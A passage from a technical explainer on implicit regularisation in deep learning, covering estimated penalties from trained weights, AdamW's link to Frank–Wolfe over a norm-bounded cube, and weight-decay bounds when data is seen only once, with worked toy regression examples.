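The high effective rank is harder to interpret because it accompanied better transfer here but a failure to generalise in the earlier task with seven sources and seven outputs. A rich set of features probably helps when later tasks need features that the first task did not, and hurts when a few shared features would have been enough.

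### Estimating a regulariser from a trained network

For most networks nobody can derive the implicit regulariser, but it may be possible to estimate it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, treat the final weights as if they minimised the loss L plus an unknown penalty R, which implies ∇R = −∇L at those weights. They choose a family of penalties and fit its coefficients by least squares, with one equation per weight.

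For example, on the small regression problem with x = [1, 2] and y = 1, gradient descent from zero reaches (0.1, 0.2) halfway to its solution. The negative gradient there is (0.5, 1). The penalty ½λ‖w‖² has gradient λw, which equals (0.5, 1) when λ = 5, so stopping early at this point gives the same weights as ridge regression with λ = 5.

Halfway through sign descent, the weights are (1/6, 1/6) and the negative gradient is again (0.5, 1). The best fit is λ = 4.5, which accounts for 90% of the squared length of the gradient. But ridge regression with that λ gives about (0.105, 0.211), so a penalty can fit the gradient well without reproducing the model. Rudoler and colleagues therefore recommend retraining with the estimated penalty as a check.

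Their method recovered known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, as well as the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. They also used it to estimate how the ℓ2 effect of dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) varies with the dropout rate and architecture.

The method cannot explain why gradient descent reaches one exact fit rather than another. At zero loss the gradient vanishes, so the estimated penalty is zero. A second version of the method compares each update with the loss gradient, but full-batch gradient descent follows that gradient exactly, so the comparison finds no difference. The estimates measure the regularisation that early stopping, dropout, mini-batches and similar changes add to full-batch gradient descent.

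### Weight decay and data seen only once

With weight decay, the weights can converge to a finite point even in classification. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that if the penalty is part of the loss and training reaches a stationary point, the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's outputs on the training examples. This resembles the span condition for linear regression, where the weights are a weighted sum of the inputs.

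AdamW instead shrinks the weights directly at each step, outside the adaptive scaling. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, explain the effect through sign descent with the same kind of decay:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − λη)wₜ − η·sign(gₜ) = (1 − λη)wₜ + λη·cₜ, where cₜ = −sign(gₜ)/λ.

The point cₜ is a corner of the cube in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, and it minimises the linearised loss over that cube. Each step moves part of the way towards cₜ. This update is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm for minimising the loss inside the cube.

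If AdamW itself converges, its limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the same constrained problem, so any weight whose gradient is not zero at the limit must lie on the cube's boundary. The theorem assumes full-batch gradients, ε = 0, β₁ ≤ β₂, and learning rates that never increase and whose sum is infinite. It applies to any continuously differentiable loss and does not require the network to be homogeneous or the data to be separable. Xie and Li give a counterexample for β₁ > β₂.

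In the small regression problem, λ = 4 limits both weights to 0.25, so AdamW can converge only to (0.25, 0.25), where the prediction is 0.75. With λ = 1, the cube contains many exact fits, and the theorem does not determine which one AdamW reaches. In this example, the weight decay determines it. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so Adam's part of the step changes both weights by the same amount, while the decay shrinks the difference between them. If AdamW converges, it therefore ends at (1/3, 1/3) from any starting point.

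By the same argument, steepest descent in the spectral norm limits each matrix's largest singular value to 1/λ. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chen and co-workers that Muon with weight decay enforces such a constraint.

Language models often train on text they see only once or a few times. They do not fit this text perfectly, so there are no perfect solutions to choose from and no positive margin to maximise. The norm bound does not require a perfect fit. For sign descent with weight decay, any excess of the largest weight over 1/λ shrinks exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, even if every gradient comes from a new random batch. With λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, so it matters only if some weights would otherwise exceed it.
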